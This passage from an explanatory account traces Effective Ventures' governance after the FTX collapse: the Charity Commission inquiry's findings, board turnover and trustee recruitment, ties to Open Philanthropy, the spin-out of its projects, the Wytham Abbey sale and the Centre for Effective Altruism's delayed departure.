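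The investigation that was reported to the Commission found no wider pattern within EV UK but concluded that the charity needed clearer complaints procedures. The trustees then updated their safeguarding policies. The Commission considered the new policies generally in line with its guidance but thought they could be more robust, and it advised the trustees on how to improve them. The report describes no advice on any other subject, so the formal advice of 3 January 2024 presumably included safeguarding.

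### How EV and the Commission presented the result

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome on the day the report came out and said the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". It quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", but left out the half of the sentence that identified "these things" as "weaknesses within the charity and its governance".

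The Charity Commission's press release (2024) was more balanced, with praise for the trustees but also concern about perceived conflicts and the confusion over two trustees' roles. The Commission reported that EV UK had strengthened its financial controls, but not that the charity had failed to follow its existing policies. It also left out the safeguarding report. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) followed the press release closely and omitted the same facts.

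Gledhill (2024), EV UK's new chief executive, gave the forum a mostly favourable summary in *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, but mentioned the lack of a formal process for identifying conflicts. One commenter had a "slightly less rosy picture" and quoted the passages on safeguarding and conflicts. The commenter was frustrated that a core organisation in a movement partly built on criticism of ineffective charities lacked some basic controls. Another had expected a bland notice closing the case, and took the Commission's praise as a sign that EV's staff had gone beyond what was required.

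Gledhill agreed that the full report was more rounded than his summary. He then summarised it more bluntly, saying that in several areas EV had been "operating below the standard the commission would expect" but had fixed the problems to the Commission's satisfaction. This is the fairest short description of the result. The Commission defines mismanagement to include any failure that may cause charitable resources to be misused, and ignoring financial policies could arguably have qualified. The Commission called it a weak point instead, probably in part because the trustees had responded so well once FTX collapsed.

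### Whether the inquiry prompted the reforms

Robinson wrote in October 2024 that none of EV's reforms were a result of the Commission's recommendations, and that EV had proactively done everything the Commission mentioned. The dates mostly support him. EV UK hired its first in-house lawyer in July 2022 and began requiring new trustees to disclose conflicts that October, both before FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures said it had started expanding its finance and legal teams before the inquiry opened. The Commission gave its formal advice only in January 2024, after about a year of reforms.

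In its 2022 accounts, Effective Ventures also listed a review of governance and board membership "scheduled for Q4 2022". This is weaker evidence, because the entry looks like an old plan that nobody had updated. The auditor signed those accounts in August 2023, by which time the review should have been over.

Safeguarding may be an exception to Robinson's claim. The Commission told the trustees that their revised safeguarding policies could be more robust. If they acted on this advice, the Commission did prompt a reform.

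A regulator can also prompt change without recommending it. The Charity Commission noted that EV UK strengthened its conflict-of-interest policies and financial controls during the 17-month investigation. Trustees who expect to show their policies to an investigator have a strong reason to improve them first. EV knew this, and had hired Mintz partly to show the Commission that it was dealing with its own problems. FTX's collapse probably set off most of the reforms, and the inquiry made them harder to postpone. But the scrutiny also hindered the work. One person who wanted a career writing such policies told Robinson that they were reluctant to do it at a charity under investigation.

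## The replacement of the boards and the closing of Effective Ventures

By October 2024, both charities had replaced everyone who was on their boards when FTX collapsed. Five trustees had left EV UK and three had left EV US. Beckstead had been on both boards. The EV UK dates below from May 2023 onwards come from *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, the list of the company's filings at Companies House, the official register.

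| Date | Person | Board | Change | Reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2023 | Owen Cotton-Barratt | EV UK | Left | Allegations of sexual misconduct |
| 2023 | Rebecca Kagan | EV US | Left | Disagreement with the boards' strategy |
| 2023 | Zach Robinson | EV US | Joined | Interim chief executive of EV US |
| 2023 | Eli Rose | EV US | Joined | Employee of Open Philanthropy |
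| 23 May 2023 | Lincoln Quirk | EV UK | Joined | Co-founder of the money-transfer company Sendwave |
| 23 August 2023 | Nick Beckstead | EV UK; also left EV US | Left | Recusal from FTX business |
| 21 September 2023 | Will MacAskill | EV UK | Left | Recusal from much of the board's work |
| 1 February 2024 | Anna Weldon | EV US | Joined | Director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy |
| 9 February 2024 | Eli Rose | EV UK | Joined | Moved from the EV US board |
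| 9 February 2024 | Johnstuart Winchell | EV UK | Joined | Founder of Good Impressions, which runs free advertising for charities |
| Announced 7 February 2024 | Nicole Ross | EV US | Left | Had wanted to leave earlier |
| 14 March 2024 | Tasha McCauley | EV UK | Left | Had wanted to leave about a year earlier |
| 20 March 2024 | Johnstuart Winchell | EV UK | Left | None given |
| 20 March 2024 | Patrick Gruban | EV UK | Joined | Entrepreneur and co-director of EA Germany |
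| 28 March 2024 | Claire Zabel | EV UK | Left | Had wanted to leave about a year earlier |

### Why the trustees left

Robinson later listed the reasons for the turnover without saying which board members they applied to, but most are easy to match using statements from the time. Recusal made it hard for Beckstead and MacAskill to do their jobs. MacAskill had to stay out of many decisions that were not about FTX itself because the effects of its collapse were important context. He had said earlier in 2023 that he would leave once EV UK found new trustees, but the search was slow and he left before it was finished.

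After Cotton-Barratt resigned, McCauley and Zabel were the only EV UK trustees who could deal with FTX matters until Quirk joined more than three months later. One forum commenter thought Beckstead and MacAskill should have resigned sooner because their conflicts were so serious. Earlier resignations would not have reduced EV UK's ability to handle FTX matters, since neither had a say in them, but would have left even fewer people to handle everything else.

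McCauley, Zabel and Ross stayed longer than they wanted to. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (Gledhill, 2024), they remained to see EV through the crisis, settle its future and find their successors. Burnout was probably one reason they wanted to leave, since Robinson listed it among the reasons for the turnover. Even after EV hired chief executives, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months, and members had other board work between meetings. Ross kept her job as head of community health at CEA.

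Kagan is the only trustee known to have left over a disagreement. EV announced that she objected to the boards' strategy and approach in the months after the collapse, and she later called for a public investigation. Winchell's exit after 40 days is unexplained. EV's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* records only the date.

### How EV chose the new trustees

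EV had previously looked for trustees who knew effective altruism and fields such as philosophy. It now gave more weight to experience of running organisations and made integrity an explicit criterion. Board members interviewed each candidate. Candidates also had to answer prompts about conflicts of interest and disclose anything in their past that might cause controversy. EV spoke to a referee the candidate chose, sought out other former colleagues and reviewed the candidate's social media. It also consulted CEA's community health team, which deals with interpersonal problems in the movement, and let project leaders object to the finalists.

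The references that EV found itself were probably the most valuable check, because candidates could not choose who gave them. EV also consulted CEA's team and the project leaders, who knew the candidates' reputations but were helping to choose their own supervisors.

Few people wanted to be trustees. The work was unpaid and time-consuming, and the last recruits would be overseeing a charity that was about to close. Until the settlements, EV could not show candidates the privileged documents describing the legal trouble they would be taking on. In a comment on Gledhill's post, Quirk wrote that he had eventually agreed to let the old trustees leave even if their replacements were "not ideal in every conceivable way". He was partly replying to a commenter who had noticed that two men and one woman were replacing three women. Quirk too would have liked a better gender balance, but thought it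 mattered less now that each project would soon have its own leaders.

EV said in *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board* (2024) that it hoped Gruban would be the last new trustee before all the projects left. So far he has been the last at EV UK, and its board still consists of Quirk, Rose and Gruban. Robinson thought three members were too few for a permanent organisation's board, because one resignation or conflict of interest can leave it unable to act. He planned to give CEA five board members after it left EV.

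### The ties to Open Philanthropy

The new boards had close ties to Open Philanthropy, EV's largest donor. After Kagan resigned, the four members of the EV US board were Beckstead, Ross, Robinson and Rose. A forum commenter pointed out that all four worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy, and called this a "conflict of interest nightmare". Another added that Robinson and Ross, as EV employees, would have to abstain from some votes, and that Beckstead could not vote on FTX. Rose, who worked for Open Philanthropy, might therefore have been the only member free to vote on a question that involved both FTX and EV's staff. He moved to the EV UK board in 2024, just before Zabel, another Open Philanthropy employee, left it.

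EV UK still relied on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding in the year to June 2025, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. The charity expected "ample warning" if Open Philanthropy decided to stop supporting a project.

This arrangement resembles the dual roles of Beckstead and MacAskill that the Charity Commission criticised. EV's newer rules on disclosure and recusal make such a conflict easier to see and manage. They do much less about dependence on a donor, because the board of a charity that gets most of its money from one donor has to consider that donor's wishes whether or not the donor's employee takes part in a decision.

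### From separation to closure

EV had first tried to reform its structure. In December 2022 EV UK gave up its control of EV US, and as part of this separation the two charities signed an affiliation agreement that covered the independence of their boards, shared resources and communication between them.

Robinson wrote that FTX's collapse had not directly caused the separation, but had made EV pay more attention to governance. Regulators in each country want to know that charities there follow their rules, and the old arrangement risked confusing them. The separation was slow and expensive, partly because lawyers charge more when they have to hurry. He thought EV could and should have done it long before FTX failed.

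After the separation, many projects still had staff or money in both charities, so a policy that applied to all of EV needed the agreement of two boards and two chief executives. The difficulty of coordinating them became one of the reasons for closing EV.

In November 2023, the month EV UK settled with the FTX estate, its trustees decided to move every project into an independent legal entity and to sponsor no new projects. Robinson (2023) announced the plan for both charities in *EV updates* that December and expected it to take one to two years.

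Most of the projects wanted to leave EV. As independent organizations, they would no longer be exposed to one another's legal risks, and each would be a less attractive target for a lawsuit than EV with its combined funds. The projects also differed in how much risk they wanted to take. Some relied on public outreach under the name of effective altruism, while others had no public link to it and gained nothing when an EV employee spoke about FTX. Shared rules tended to be compromises that annoyed each project in a different way.

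Another argument for independence was that each project would have its own board to oversee it. EV's trustees worked much longer hours than most charity trustees, but they had to divide their time among the projects, so each project got less of it than an ordinary charity gets from its board.

However, each project would have to run its own finance, legal and personnel operations, which is hardest for the smallest ones. New projects would lose a sponsor that knew their field. Robinson still saw demand for such a sponsor, but thought somebody should start a new one rather than try to repair EV.

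The case for unlinking risks is strong, but it overlooks that EV's pooled money had also worked as a kind of insurance. When FTX's promised grants failed to arrive, EV absorbed a shortfall that might have ruined a small independent charity. Breaking up the pool stops one project's failure from spreading, but it also makes each project more likely to fail on its own. The projects also still share a dependence on Open Philanthropy, and a cut in its funding would hurt many of them at once.

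### The spin-outs

A spin-out is the move of a sponsored project into its own legal entity. The projects left EV UK on these dates, which come from Effective Ventures' accounts for 2024 and those for 2025:

| Project | Spin-out from EV UK completed |
|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 |
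| Forethought | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | 11 April 2025 |

Some projects set up more than one organisation to become independent. Giving What We Can created new entities in the US, the UK and Canada. 80,000 Hours established two, with separate boards that both include Weldon, who by then had left the EV board and become CEA's chief operating officer. Alex Lawsen, who sits with her on the board overseeing 80,000 Hours' main operations, worked at Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours gained the dedicated board it had lacked, but drew members from the same small circle.

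The projects lost the support of EV's operations staff, and EA Funds had depended on it more than the others. EA Funds had only two full-time employees, although its turnover was at least tens of millions and it made grants under complicated rules in several countries, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (Caleb, Zach and Oscar, 2025). It therefore chose to merge with CEA instead of becoming independent, which also meant that the two needed only one set of new legal entities. To prepare for the move, they planned to stop processing new grants for two months in the summer of 2025.

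The two had been a single project until 2020, when they separated so that each could have a narrower focus. The closure of Effective Ventures later pushed one of its projects into CEA. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that the merger concentrated decisions in one organisation and that grant-makers inside CEA might favour its interests, but they judged that stability was worth these drawbacks.

### The shrinking accounts and the sale of Wytham Abbey

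EV UK's income fell from £62.0 million in the year to June 2023 to £31.7 million in 2024 and £12.1 million in 2025. The spin-outs explain only part of this fall. Longview and BlueDot were the only projects in the table to leave before July 2024, and both left more than halfway through the financial year, yet that year's income almost halved. Some donors may have saved their money for the new organisations, and a large grant can raise one year's income while paying for several years of work.

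Spending fell much less. In the year to June 2025 EV UK spent £37.5 million, about three times its income, and its funds shrank from £43.3 million to £17.8 million. The charity no longer prepares its accounts on the assumption that it will continue to operate, because the trustees intend to close it. They did not report any trouble paying its debts.

Of the £37.5 million, £8.6 million was a write-down of Wytham Abbey, the conference venue near Oxford that had cost about £15 million. Open Philanthropy, not FTX, funded the purchase, but Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, later wrote that FTX's huge promises had made money seem plentiful and lowered the standard for such grants. He regretted not objecting. The building was easy to mock as an "effective altruist castle", and the mockery hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

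Open Philanthropy had agreed with EV that it could ask for a sale if the venue proved too expensive for what it achieved. It later asked for one, and in March 2024 EV UK decided to close the project and sell the venue. Rose had joined the board by then, and Zabel had not yet left. EV did not say in its announcement whether either took part in the decision.

Habryka objected that the sale made no economic sense, because the house would either stand empty for a long time or sell at a huge discount. He suspected the real motive was public relations. The Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the project replied that, by the funder's new standard, the running costs alone exceeded the value of the events. The employee added that reputation had been among the ten most important considerations but not the top three.

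Both parts of Habryka's forecast were right. EV UK first asked for roughly what it had paid for the property, then cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts. It completed the sale for £6 million in November 2025, about a year and a half after the last events there. The write-down was more than two and a half times what EV UK had paid to settle with the FTX estate.

The loss weakens the argument for selling the venue, which rested partly on the good that the money tied up in the building could do elsewhere, because that money turned out to be far less than the purchase price. It does not show that EV should have kept the venue open, since the evaluator's objection to the running costs did not depend on the value of the house. EV could have waited for a better market, but did not want to speculate on property. It said that the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, including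 EV itself.

### The last project

CEA was supposed to leave EV and merge with EA Funds on 1 July 2025. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1.45 million to the cost of its departure, in simultaneous grants of $460,000 through EV UK and $990,000 through EV US. The merger took place on time, but CEA remained part of EV. In February 2026, Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reported that the spin-out had taken longer than planned and that they hoped to complete it in early to mid-2026.

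By then CEA, with EA Funds, was the only project left in EV. A reader asked why it was still leaving, and was told that EV's structure required a chief executive in each country, while CEA's new structure would need only one in total. Leaving also meant that CEA had to build the departments EV had once provided. CEA's operations team grew from five people to 16 during 2025, and nine of the staff who joined CEA that year came from EV's operations team.

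Neither CEA nor EV seems to have announced a completed spin-out since. In April 2026 CEA's website still described it as an EV project. Effective Ventures still listed a board for EV US in June, with Robinson as chief executive, and the Charity Commission's *Charity overview* still included EV UK in July. Both charities therefore probably still exist in late 2026, and CEA may still be part of them. EV UK once expected to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", but in its latest accounts, which the trustees approved in January 2026, it expected to do so in "2026 or beyond".
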